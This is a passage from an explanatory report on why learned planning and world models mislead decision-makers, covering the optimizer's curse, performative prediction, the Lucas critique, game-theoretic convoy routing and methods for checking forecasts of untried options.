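So far every plan is worth the same, so the only harm is disappointment. But suppose the unfamiliar plans are worth only 0.30. The best of them will still look worth about 0.80, so the search will choose it over 900 better plans. The search would usually choose a familiar plan only if the unfamiliar ones were worth less than about 0.16. A more powerful search makes the overestimate larger. With 10,000 unfamiliar plans worth 0.50 each, the best would look worth about 1.27.

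Decision analysts call the general problem the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. With three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With 30, it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about the paper.

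The optimizer's curse weakens when some options are much better than others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for this effect, because a simulation error in the original paper had made the disappointment look too small. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. When they are three apart, it falls to 0.07. A search program that produces thousands of variations on the same plan is more exposed to the curse, because many of its options are about equally good.

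The same problem arises in offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn how to act from a fixed set of records, without trying anything out. *RENEW* (2026) explains that the world model is unreliable outside those records, and that a program planning with it will find and exploit the unreliable parts. A military staff choosing a plan for a war is in much the same position. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

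### Realistic video and wrong physics

A planner may be able to spot some bad predictions by looking at them. Baraldi and colleagues catalogued failures of world models for driving and robotics. In one video, a blue car appeared from the back of a truck. In another, a car changed direction abruptly and traffic lights floated in the air. A robot model that was asked to show a red object being taken out of a pot and put on a burner moved only the lid. Cars driven by copies of the same model crashed into one another.

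They also had other AI models score six video models from 1 to 4 on visual quality, consistency over time, instruction following, physics and, for driving scenes, traffic rules. The average scores ranged from 2.3 to 2.7. The video models did best at following instructions, with scores of 3.0 to 3.2, and worst at keeping objects consistent over time, with 1.8 to 2.2. Baraldi and colleagues consider human judges more reliable than AI judges.

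Errors that look right are more dangerous than obvious ones, such as a floating traffic light. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) found that these realistic-looking errors are common. The researchers filmed 66 physical experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, then gave video models the start of each recording and had them generate the next five seconds. The Physics-IQ score measures how closely the generated movement matches the real movement. A score of 100 means that the generated video is as close to the recording as a second take of the same experiment.

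The best of eight models, a version of VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. Another AI model, asked to pick out the fake in pairs of videos, identified Sora's only 55.6% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. In a video from Runway Gen 3, somebody lowers a burning match into a glass of water, and a candle appears and catches fire, though each frame looks fine by itself. Lumiere turned a red pool table green, presumably because most pool tables in its training data were green.

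The ranking of the models is less certain than the gap between all of them and reality. VideoPoet's best version was given up to three seconds of video, while Sora was given only a single frame and also lost points for cutting to new camera angles. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, but with eight models they could easily have missed a moderate one. Their results show that a model can produce very realistic video and still get the physics badly wrong.

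Newer models have improved, though unevenly. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected more than half of the test's 198 examples, many of which had unclear instructions or irrelevant movement in the recording. On the corrected test, which uses a slightly different scale, six recent models scored between 25 and 35. On the original scale, a single run of Sora 2 from October 2025 had reached 42.8, well above the earlier record. By April 2026, Sora 2 scored only 12.7 with the same instructions and 25.3 with better ones. An office that tests an online model once and then relies on it for a year may be using a quite different model from the one it tested.

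People can also deliberately make a world model fail. In *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026), researchers corrupted the information that a driving model received about its surroundings, but the videos it generated still looked normal. When they used those videos to train other driving software, its planning became about 20% worse, while its ability to detect objects fell by only about 4%. A check of object detection alone would have missed most of the damage. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that even without an attacker, a world model's faults can spread to planners trained on its output.

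According to *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), an enemy can also search for situations in which a world model already fails. This is a form of model exploitation carried out by the enemy. An enemy who knows which model a headquarters relies on has a reason to fight in ways that model predicts badly.

### What the remedies can and can't fix

One way to detect unfamiliar plans is to train several models on the same data and see how much they disagree. The models should agree about daytime convoys, because the records largely determine the answer, and disagree about 60 trucks at night. A search program can then subtract a penalty from the value of plans on which they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general formula:

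r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where r is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u is the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Smith and Winkler recommend a different correction, which combines each estimate with what planners believed beforehand and gives uncertain estimates less weight. Suppose experience suggests that plans are worth 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation τ of 0.10. If σ is the standard deviation of the model's error, then

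adjusted value = 0.50 + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − 0.50)

The fraction is 0.8 for familiar plans and 0.2 for unfamiliar ones. Here is what each correction does to the winners from the 1,000 plans:

| | Best familiar plan | Best unfamiliar plan |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model's estimate | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| With a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| With a penalty, λ = 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
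| With Smith and Winkler's correction | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The small penalty doesn't change the choice. In this example, the familiar plan wins only if λ is above about 2.3. But a large penalty also rules out good unfamiliar plans. With λ at 3, an unfamiliar plan really worth 0.90 would typically score 0.30 and lose to a familiar plan worth 0.50.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) tested different penalties for uncertainty on a four-legged robot. With penalties of 0.5 or less, the program scored high in simulation because it was exploiting the model's errors. With a penalty of 1.0, progress in simulation matched the final results well. The researchers could find the right penalty by testing several, but a staff planning a war cannot run such tests.

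Both corrections also depend on knowing which predictions are uncertain. If planners wrongly assumed that σ was 0.05 for every plan, Smith and Winkler's correction would leave the best unfamiliar plan at 0.90. Disagreement between models is only a rough guide to σ, because models can share a mistake. If five models all assume that each truck takes a minute to cross the ford, they will all predict that 60 trucks take an hour, and none will predict the mud. Five models trained on the patrol log without the threat level would likewise all predict that patrols cause attacks.

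*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that prediction errors outside the data usually coincide with high measured uncertainty, but that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make performance worse. It is also unclear what the prior belief should be, as one reader of the forum post objected. For a kind of war that nobody has fought, experts may disagree about the prior as much as about the plan.

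Some researchers try to do without penalties. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses long simulated runs without them. It notes that the spread of predictions across several models reflects both gaps in what the models have learned and real randomness in events. A penalty based on that spread can therefore count against a plan just because its result depends on chance, such as the weather.

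Known physics can fill some gaps better than more data of the same kind. If engineers write a truck's weight, fuel consumption and top speed into the program, it won't predict that a convoy will drive 900 kilometres on fuel for 600, even on a route that no convoy has used. But somebody still has to measure the depth of any ford on the route, and there are no equations for what the enemy's supply officer will do. Baraldi and colleagues suggest using written logical rules as a guardrail for robots, but concede that existing methods of this kind have trouble in unfamiliar situations.

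Short horizons limit how far errors can accumulate. A program can simulate a few steps from each of many recorded states instead of simulating one long run, but it may then miss benefits that arrive later. For example, sending scouts ahead of a convoy takes time and brings no benefit in the first hour, so a program that simulates only that hour will never recommend it.

Replanning after each action also helps, because it replaces predictions with observations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this among the main remedies for long rollouts, and *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating the model's error during use and adjusting the safety assessment to match. Replanning suits a robot, which gets new sensor readings many times a second and can usually stop. It helps much less with a decision such as bombing a bridge, because planners may not see the error until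 the bridge has been destroyed.

The most cautious remedy is abstention, which means giving no prediction when a plan leaves the data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something close to this by stopping a simulated run when it enters an unfamiliar region. It also derives a limit on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best possible one. That limit depends on the penalties the best plan would incur and its chance of entering an unfamiliar region, so the guarantee is weak if nobody has tried the best plan.

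When the model abstains, the staff still has to decide whether to send the 60 trucks. Doing nothing may be just as far outside the model's data, for example if the town has never gone a month without supplies. Sometimes the staff can collect a little of the missing data first. Sending ten trucks on one night would show how much darkness slows them down, but not what 60 trucks would do to the bank of the ford.

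## What happens when people react to the plan or the forecast?

A plan can fail even when the data cover it well, because people may change their behaviour in response to the plan. Suppose convoys can reach a town by road A or road B. An opponent has one ambush party, which attacks any convoy on the road it is watching. In the last 1,000 days, the party watched road A on 800 days and road B on 200. A model trained on these records predicts a 20% chance of ambush on road B, so the headquarters sends every convoy that way. The opponent notices and moves the party to road B, which raises the chance of ambush there to 100%.

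Ten times as many records from before the move would still have given 20%, and the model would take longer to recover. If it counts every day equally, it will recommend road B until the party has spent more than 600 further days there. With 10,000 old records in the same proportions, that would take more than 6,000 days.

Using only recent data doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the headquarters checks which road the party was on last week and sends this week's convoys down the other one. An opponent who goes wherever the convoys went last week will catch them every second week. If the opponent works out the headquarters' rule, they can switch roads every week and catch every convoy.

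### The Lucas critique

The best-known statement of this problem comes from economics. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), criticised the statistical models that economists used to compare policies. In simplified notation, they had the form

next state = F(current state, policy, b)

where b stands for numbers that describe how people behave, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. Economists estimated b from past data, put a new policy into the formula and left b unchanged. But people decide how much to spend or invest partly by what they expect the government to do. If λ describes the rule that the government follows, b depends on it:

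next state = F(current state, policy, b(λ))

Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts, but he argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and rarely used data from before 1947, which he took as a sign that the coefficients in those equations were drifting.

One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Take a machine that costs $100,000 and loses 15% of its value each year, and a firm whose capital costs it 14% a year. (Lucas uses these two rates. The price and a credit of 10% are invented, and the sums leave out the tax on profits.) The cost of having the machine for a year is the purchase price plus 14%, minus what the machine is worth at the end:

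no credit: 100,000 × 1.14 − 85,000 = $29,000

permanent credit: 90,000 × 1.14 − 76,500 = $26,100

credit for this year only: 90,000 × 1.14 − 85,000 = $17,600

A permanent credit makes the used machine worth less, because buyers can always get a new one for $90,000. If the credit is about to end, new machines will soon cost the full price again, so firms have a reason to buy before it does. The temporary credit saves them $11,400, about four times as much as the permanent one.

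The standard method of the time assumed that firms expected every investment tax credit to last. Lucas calculated that the true effect on investment would be about 4.5 times the standard estimate if a credit typically lasts one year and then disappears for five, and about seven times if it comes and goes constantly. He expected the 4.5 figure to be somewhat smaller in a model with more realistic delays.

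These figures come from theory, not from observing firms, and Keynesian economists later questioned whether such shifts explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. But whatever the exact multiple, even a century of data on permanent credits would not show how firms respond to a temporary one.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

People can also react to a forecast, or to decisions based on it, which makes the forecast performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation program that recommends a side road to people leaving a concert. So many drivers take the road that it is no longer the fastest route.

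Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this into mathematics. Let θ be the adjustable values of a model, and D(θ) the distribution of the data after people start using that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a case z, its performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if its PR is the lowest possible. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces:

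θ_stable = the θ′ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

Retraining a stable model on the new data gives the same model back.

A forecast can become accurate by changing the outcome it predicts. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose 10% of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the actual default rate (the numbers are invented). The bank forecasts 10%, and 15% default. It retrains the model on that result and forecasts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the forecasts rise towards 20%, the level at which the forecast and the actual default rate match.

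At that stable point, half of the defaults happen only because of the forecast. The 20% forecast also doesn't minimize the bank's own measure of error, the average squared error. That error is 0.16, but if the bank forecast 0% for everyone, only 10% would default and the error would be 0.10. Retraining would never settle on 0%, because the bank would see that 10% had defaulted and raise its forecast to match.

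Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best fit, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the bank, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each time. If each percentage point added to the forecast raised the default rate by 1.2 points instead, both would climb until they reached 100%.

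When the condition fails, retraining may never settle on one forecast. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining therefore switches the forecast between 0 and 1 forever, much as the headquarters kept changing roads.

Retraining can also converge on a bad model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining reliably converges if ε is below γ/β. But when ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, it converges on the model with the highest performative risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that the data a model produces is enough to check whether it is stable, but showing that it is optimal requires knowing how people would react to every alternative.

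*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, beyond the threshold, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Researchers know of no fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this obstacle in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by choosing at random among several models. They start with a learning method whose average error over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A random choice among the models this method produces along the way is then stable, however people react. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, such a method could make smaller and smaller adjustments and hover around ½.

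The result also covers abrupt reactions, such as the possible jump in graduation at Wisconsin's cut-off for high-risk pupils.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it false. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions. In a calibrated set of predictions, for example, events given a 50% chance happen half the time. But these predictions may be useless for telling one case from another. A forecast of "50% on each road" could be calibrated without helping anyone choose a road.

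### Choosing a road against an opponent who adapts

If neither road is reliably safer, the headquarters can still choose how predictable to be. Let p be the probability that a convoy takes road A, and q the probability that the ambush party is there. The chance of an ambush is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the headquarters chooses between the two roads at random with equal probability, the opponent's party catches 50% of the convoys on average, whatever the opponent does. Any other split is worse against an opponent who discovers it. For instance, if the headquarters sends 80% of its convoys down road B, the party can stay on road B and catch 80% of all convoys.

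The model forecasts a 20% chance of ambush on road B, compared with 50% when a coin toss decides the road, but its forecast holds only until the opponent notices the pattern. Over ten convoys, tossing a coin leads to five ambushes on average. Always using road B leads to fewer only if at least seven convoys have used it before the opponent starts ambushing that road every time.

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) compared it with US military doctrine, using two battles of the Second World War. Under that doctrine, commanders were supposed to choose the most promising course of action given what the enemy could do. This rule can't settle which road the convoys should take, because the enemy could ambush every convoy on either one. Choosing a road at random for each convoy cuts the worst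 case from 100% of convoys ambushed to 50%.

Game theory also shows how to weight the choice when one road is more dangerous. Suppose an ambush would destroy nine trucks on road A, which runs through a gorge, and three on road B. If the convoy takes A with probability p, its expected loss is 9p trucks when the ambush party is on A and 3(1 − p) when it is on B. These are equal when p is ¼, which limits the expected loss to 2.25 trucks per convoy. If the convoy chose by a fair coin, the party could wait in the gorge and destroy an average of 4.5.

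Military analysts have worked on similar problems for decades. *A Game Theory Model of Convoy Routing* condenses a 1953 study for the US Navy in which one side assigns ships and escorts to routes and the other assigns submarines. *A game theoretic approach to convoy routing* (Smith, 2009) calculates random strategies for both convoys and the teams that clear their routes. A US Army monograph, *The Use of Game Theory at the Operational Level*, argues that staff officers can use simple versions to compare courses of action. It lists three traditional obstacles: the complexity of operations, the way actors keep responding to one another, and mathematics that most staff officers haven't learned.

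The answers depend on assumptions about the opponent. A second ambush party would make both roads deadly, and so would a spy who reported each coin toss. Tossing a coin limits the risk to 50% whatever the opponent wants, but it is the best policy only if the opponent is trying to catch convoys. If the party is mostly on road A to guard a depot and won't leave, the headquarters should keep using road B.

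Even historians can get these assumptions wrong. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* reports that facts revealed long after Haywood published his paper are relevant to the core of his analysis.

### Deception

An opponent who knows that a headquarters relies on past records can try to manipulate them. The ambush party might stage minor raids on road A for months so that the forecast risk for road B stays low, then wait on road B for the one convoy that carries ammunition. Choosing the road by coin flip protects against this trick because the choice doesn't depend on the records.

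In the closest research, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data to simulate loan applicants who changed details such as their number of credit lines to get a better score, without becoming any more likely to repay. They prove that retraining the model can cope with this if the manipulation is weak enough. But the simulated applicants follow a formula, and a military deceiver can choose a trick that no formula includes. Researchers have fooled a driving model in the laboratory with corrupted inputs, but there seems to be no public record of an army deceiving an enemy's learned planning model in wartime.

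### Forecasts of hostility

Suppose country X's model predicts that country Y will mobilise. X mobilises as a precaution, and Y mobilises in response. The forecast will look correct in the log, although Y might have done nothing if X had waited.

In 1981 the Soviet Union began an intelligence programme called RYAN to watch for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, according to *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) reported in 1990 that a special KGB unit ran a related computer model, VRYAN. The model was meant to measure the balance of forces and warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that striking first might seem justified.

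Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped it decide when to launch a nuclear war* quotes the board's finding that the Soviets were "highly dependent on a computer model" during the war scare of the early 1980s. The model, VRYAN, used a database of more than 40,000 weighted elements.

The board also concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger" during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2015) considers the board's report proof that the war scare was real. The CIA study also concludes that Soviet fears were probably genuine. But the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* notes that historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

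The model's existence and the dependence on it are documented, but the claim that it brought war closer is an interpretation. No war followed, and Soviet leaders might have been just as frightened without a computer.

### Similar models on both sides

If both sides plan with models, each side's forecasts become part of what the other has to predict. Suppose countries X and Y each mobilise only if they expect the other to. If both countries' models forecast peace, neither mobilises, and if both forecast mobilisation, both do. The forecasts are right in either case. Each outcome is stable, so retraining the models won't move the countries from mobilisation to peace.

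Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to several forecasters whose models jointly shape the data. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists related methods that look for a Nash equilibrium among competing or cooperating agents. These methods can find an outcome that lasts, but in the example above that outcome might be the one where both armies have mobilised.

A simpler danger arises when both sides use the same model. If the ambushers have a copy of the convoy planners' program and the same records, they can run it to find out the route. Choosing the route at random won't help if the ambushers know the starting value the program uses to generate its random numbers. The risk is theoretical so far, since no public account seems to describe rival military planning systems interacting in a real conflict.

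### When planners can predict the reaction

Lucas argued that economists could still estimate how people respond to a stable rule that everyone understands, such as a tax credit that switches on automatically in a recession. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* soon took a similar approach, letting expectations respond to policy in two existing models of the American economy.

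Lucas added that governments must share their plans with citizens if they want to forecast how citizens will respond. A finance ministry can do this by publishing its rule. A military headquarters can't publish its convoy schedule, but it could safely announce that it sets the schedule by coin toss, because knowing this doesn't help the opponent.

Miller and colleagues propose first estimating how people react to predictions, then using that estimate to choose the best model. The bank could set interest rates for some randomly chosen borrowers as if their risk were 0%, and for others as if it were 20%. It would see default rates of 10% and 20%, and could draw a straight line between them to estimate the default rates for predictions in between. Miller and colleagues prove that for certain simple kinds of reaction, this approach needs much less data than trial and error.

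Companies have successfully predicted how people will react. For example, Ascarza's uplift models identified customers whom an offer would persuade to stay. But those customers weren't trying to outwit the company. Much of the theory of performative prediction also assumes that people always react to the same model in the same way, but an ambush party that learns from experience is unlikely to do so.

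Military planners have also anticipated an enemy's move, though in the clearest example people made the prediction rather than a learned model. In early 1943 a Japanese convoy had to sail from Rabaul to Lae along either the north or the south coast of New Britain. Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, explains that the convoy had too few escorts to split up, and that the Americans knew its destination and date from radio intercepts. According to the Royal Australian Air Force, Allied planners correctly deduced its likely route. Codebreaking gave them information that a model trained only on past voyages would not have had.

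Planners who can't predict a reaction may still be able to put an upper limit on its size. Suppose the ambush party needs time to move, so at most a quarter of the ambushes planned for road A could shift to road B before the next convoy. The risk on road B is then at most 20% + ¼ × 80% = 40%, so the convoy should take road B instead of tossing a coin, which carries a 50% risk. If half of the ambushes could shift, the limit for road B would be 60%, and tossing a coin would give the lower maximum risk.

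## How can a forecast be checked when most options are never tried?

Testers can count a classifier's mistakes on labelled data, but they can check far fewer of a planning model's predictions. Suppose a headquarters makes 100 decisions in a year, each between three courses of action, and a model predicts the result of every option. At the end of the year, the staff can check only 100 of the 300 predictions, because the other 200 concern plans that nobody carried out.

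The 100 plans aren't a random sample of the 300 either, because commanders pick the ones they expect to work. A model could be accurate about those 100 and badly wrong about the other 200, and a commander comparing options needs it to be right about both.

### Trials and replays

A randomised trial comes closest to showing the result of an untried option. Testers can have a planning model predict the trial's result in advance, then compare the prediction with the outcome. But it takes many cases to tell a good model from a mediocre one. In the patrol example, patrols cut the attack rate by 12.5 percentage points. A trial with 100 districts in each group would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 25 points. That would barely establish that patrols help, and predicted reductions of 5 and 20 points would both fall within the interval.

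Replaying past decisions takes fewer resources. Testers give the model what the staff knew at the time and compare its predictions with what happened. This can expose a model that gets even ordinary cases wrong. But if the model recommends a different plan from the one the commander chose, the records don't show how that plan would have turned out. Suppose the model agrees with the commander in 70 of 100 decisions. Testers can score its predictions for those 70 plans, but not for the plans it recommended in the other 30, the only cases where following the model would have changed the decision.

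Testers also have to remove anything the staff learned later. For example, a map drawn after the battle may mark an ambush site that nobody knew about in the morning.

### Reweighting the record

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new decision rule would perform, using records made under an old one. A policy, in this sense, gives the probability of each action in each situation. If μ is the old policy and π the new one, the basic estimate is

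V(π) = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

where n is the number of past cases, xᵢ is the situation in case i, aᵢ the action and rᵢ the result. The fraction gives a case more weight if the new policy would choose its action more often than the old one did.

Suppose a headquarters drew lots to send 80 of 100 convoys through a valley and 20 through the hills (the figures are invented). Of these, 56 valley convoys and 18 hill convoys arrived. The staff want to know what would happen if they split the convoys equally. Each hill convoy gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each valley convoy 0.5/0.8 = 0.625:

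estimated arrivals = (18 × 2.5 + 56 × 0.625) / 100 = 80%

Only 74% of the convoys arrived under the old policy. In this simple case, the staff could get the same answer by averaging the two arrival rates, 90% and 70%. The formula is useful when the probabilities vary from case to case, for example if the old policy sent fuel trucks through the hills more often.

The method can't evaluate an action the old policy never took, such as sending 60 trucks at night, because the formula would divide by zero. Analysts also need to know the old probabilities. If officers chose the road by judgement, analysts must estimate them from the records, and anything the officers noticed but didn't write down can bias the result.

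Long plans cause another problem, because the weights multiply. Suppose a plan involves ten decisions, and at each one the old policy had a 50% chance of choosing what the new plan prescribes. Only about one past campaign in 1,024 will match the whole plan, and that one gets a weight of 1,024. The estimate then depends almost entirely on how one campaign turned out. And if the enemy would respond to the new policy by moving its ambushes, reweighting the old results won't show how the new policy would perform.

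### Past battles and expert opinion

Analysts can test a combat simulator by entering the forces, terrain and orders from a past battle and comparing the simulated losses with the real ones. In the 1990s Stephen Biddle, a defence analyst, used a detailed reconstruction of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which American troops destroyed an Iraqi armoured force in February 1991 with very few losses. When he changed the conditions, for example by having the Iraqis prepare their positions properly, the simulated Americans suffered much heavier losses. Historians can check the original run against the historical record, but not the altered runs, because those versions of the battle never happened.

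Even a match with history is weaker evidence than it looks, because a simulator usually has adjustable numbers for things like morale and training, and an analyst who knows who won can adjust them until the simulation produces the same winner. A mismatch doesn't prove the simulator wrong either, since a battle happens only once and its result may have been a fluke to which a good simulator would rightly give a 10% chance. A better test is to set all the adjustable numbers using some battles, then predict others without changing them.

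Probasco and colleagues write that few tactical or operational models not based on physics have ever been adequately validated. They cite a 2022 paper by Minguela-Castro, Heradio and Cerrada, but their one sentence on this gives no count of models and doesn't define "adequately". Armed forces may also have validated some models in secret. The claim is still plausible, because nobody can repeat a campaign to check a model the way engineers can fire a missile a hundred times on a test range to check its trajectory. Models that haven't been adequately validated may still work, but evidence that they do is lacking.

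When there is no suitable battle to compare a forecast with, armies often ask experienced officers whether a plan or a simulated result looks right, as judges did in the DASH experiments. Officers can spot an aircraft with the wrong sensor or a convoy that arrives impossibly early, but they can't know how an untried plan would turn out. They may also share the simulator's assumptions, especially if people like them wrote its rules. Experts ranked IFPV's air-attack plans in almost the same order as its simulator, but both rankings may reflect the same mistake about the defenders. Reviewers are more useful if they write down their own predictions before they see the model's.

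### Estimates of civilian deaths

Before many planned strikes, the US military estimates how many civilians the weapon is likely to harm. Investigators can later try to count the dead, which makes these estimates easier to check than most predictions about a plan.

In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported on strikes by the American-led coalition in northern Iraq. They chose three areas and looked for every strike site there, instead of starting from reports of deaths. About one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The three areas weren't a random sample of the war, so the rate elsewhere may have been different. The coalition's rate was based on what it acknowledged after the strikes, which depended partly on how hard it looked for civilian deaths, so the comparison doesn't show what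 planners had predicted.

In 2021 Azmat Khan published findings from more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties. The files show a lot about how strikes go wrong, but each one began with an allegation. Suppose planners predicted no civilian deaths in each of 1,000 strikes and were wrong about 50 of them. If people reported 40 of those 50 and 20 harmless strikes, an investigator who looked only at the reports would find that the prediction was wrong in 67% of cases, although it was wrong in only 5% of all strikes.

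Investigating every strike would still leave out the ones that commanders cancelled because the estimated death toll was too high. A commander who approves only strikes with low estimates will tend to pick those whose death tolls were underestimated, much as the house buyer got only the houses that the model overvalued. Planners may therefore need to allow for more deaths than estimated, even if the method is unbiased overall. No public dataset seems to pair advance estimates with independent investigations for a random sample of strikes.

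### Societies with known rules

In a simulated society, testers can run every option and see all the results. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used simulated societies to test social science methods in a programme called Ground Truth. According to DARPA (2017), the programme's manager, Adam Russell, wanted simulated worlds whose causes and rules the testers understood because they had created them.

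*The Ground Truth program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes how four teams built simulations of urban life, financial governance, disaster response and geopolitical conflict. Separate research teams studied these simulated worlds as if they were real, by requesting data, interviews and experiments. A test team relayed and filtered all messages between the builders and the researchers so that the builders couldn't give away the rules.

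The research teams first had to explain each society with a diagram of what caused what. They then had to predict outcomes, including outcomes under conditions that had not occurred, and finally prescribe actions to reach a goal. The builders carried out these actions in the simulation and compared the results with those of doing nothing and with the best results the builders could find themselves.

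Two teams, led by the University of Chicago and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, took all the tests in each of three rounds. Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2022), in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?*, report their scores. Here are those from the final round:

| Society | Team | Real causal links found | Acceptable predictions | Acceptable prescriptions |
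|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban life | Chicago | 17% | 32% | 100% |
| Urban life | Johns Hopkins | 15% | 28% | 100% |
| Financial governance | Chicago | 15% | 50% | 33% |
| Financial governance | Johns Hopkins | 15% | 75% | 83% |
| Disaster response | Chicago | 7% | 44% | 83% |
| Disaster response | Johns Hopkins | 16% | 31% | 66% |

A fault in the geopolitical simulation made it impossible to score predictions and prescriptions there. The questions also differed between societies, so a higher score in one society may just mean that its questions were easier.

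Both teams' explanations were poor. In all three rounds, neither team found more than 27% of the causal links in a society, and at most 43% of the links a team proposed were real. Yet the teams scored higher on prescription than on prediction in 16 of 18 cases. In the second round, the Johns Hopkins team got only 4% of its predictions about urban life right, but 100% of its prescriptions. One likely reason is that some prescriptions earned credit just for moving the outcome in the right direction, which is easier than predicting its size. A commander who only needs to know whether an action will help may not need an accurate forecast.

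Better forecasts didn't guarantee better advice, though. Between the second and third rounds, the Chicago team's predictions about financial governance improved from 11% to 50%, while its prescriptions fell from 50% to 33%.

The teams blamed some of their early difficulties on a shortage of data, so the organisers gave them complete datasets for the last round of predictions and prescriptions. Naugle and colleagues nevertheless found no significant link between how much data a team collected and its scores. Teams that better understood cause and effect in a society did not clearly make better predictions either, perhaps because their prediction software mostly didn't use their causal diagrams. Causal understanding mattered much more in a statistical model of the prescription scores that combined four factors. But the researchers selected those four from 22 candidates to explain only 18 scores,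 so the result could easily be a coincidence.

A conference abstract, *Using simulations as test beds for social science research methods*, compares these artificial societies to wind tunnels. Aircraft engineers trust wind tunnels because they have compared the results with real flights. In Ground Truth, nobody made the equivalent comparison with real societies, and Naugle and colleagues call this comparison a major need for future work. A method that works in a simple society whose rules never change may still fail in a real one, though if it fails even in the simple society, it is probably not ready.

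### Asking what would have happened

Intelligence agencies face this problem too. After a failure, a review may conclude that analysts would have foreseen the attack if they had questioned an assumption. This claim is counterfactual, and agencies turn such claims into training and rules. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, from the American intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, notes that there is little evidence that these lessons are usually the right ones. IARPA created the FOCUS programme to find better methods.

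In IARPA's FOCUS programme, hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations, because the organisers could change one decision and rerun a simulation, which they couldn't do with real history. IARPA says FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its public summary gives no scores.

Some numbers come from an IARPA-funded contest that was probably part of the programme. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes how participants trained on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego, and then worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days. Each team answered six questions about each of three counterfactual scenarios. Members looked at similar past cases, drew a causal model with at least five factors and made a forecast, then discussed their disagreements and revised the forecast.

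The researchers compared ways of combining the three members' forecasts. The best method used each person's first forecast as well as the revised one, and lowered the error by 0.0066 compared with a simple average. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about the factual outcome made the result slightly worse, by 0.0019. These differences are tiny, and it isn't clear from the poster whether they are larger than chance would produce. They give no support for choosing advisers on what might have happened by how accurate they are about what did happen.

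### Does a learned model prefer the right plan?

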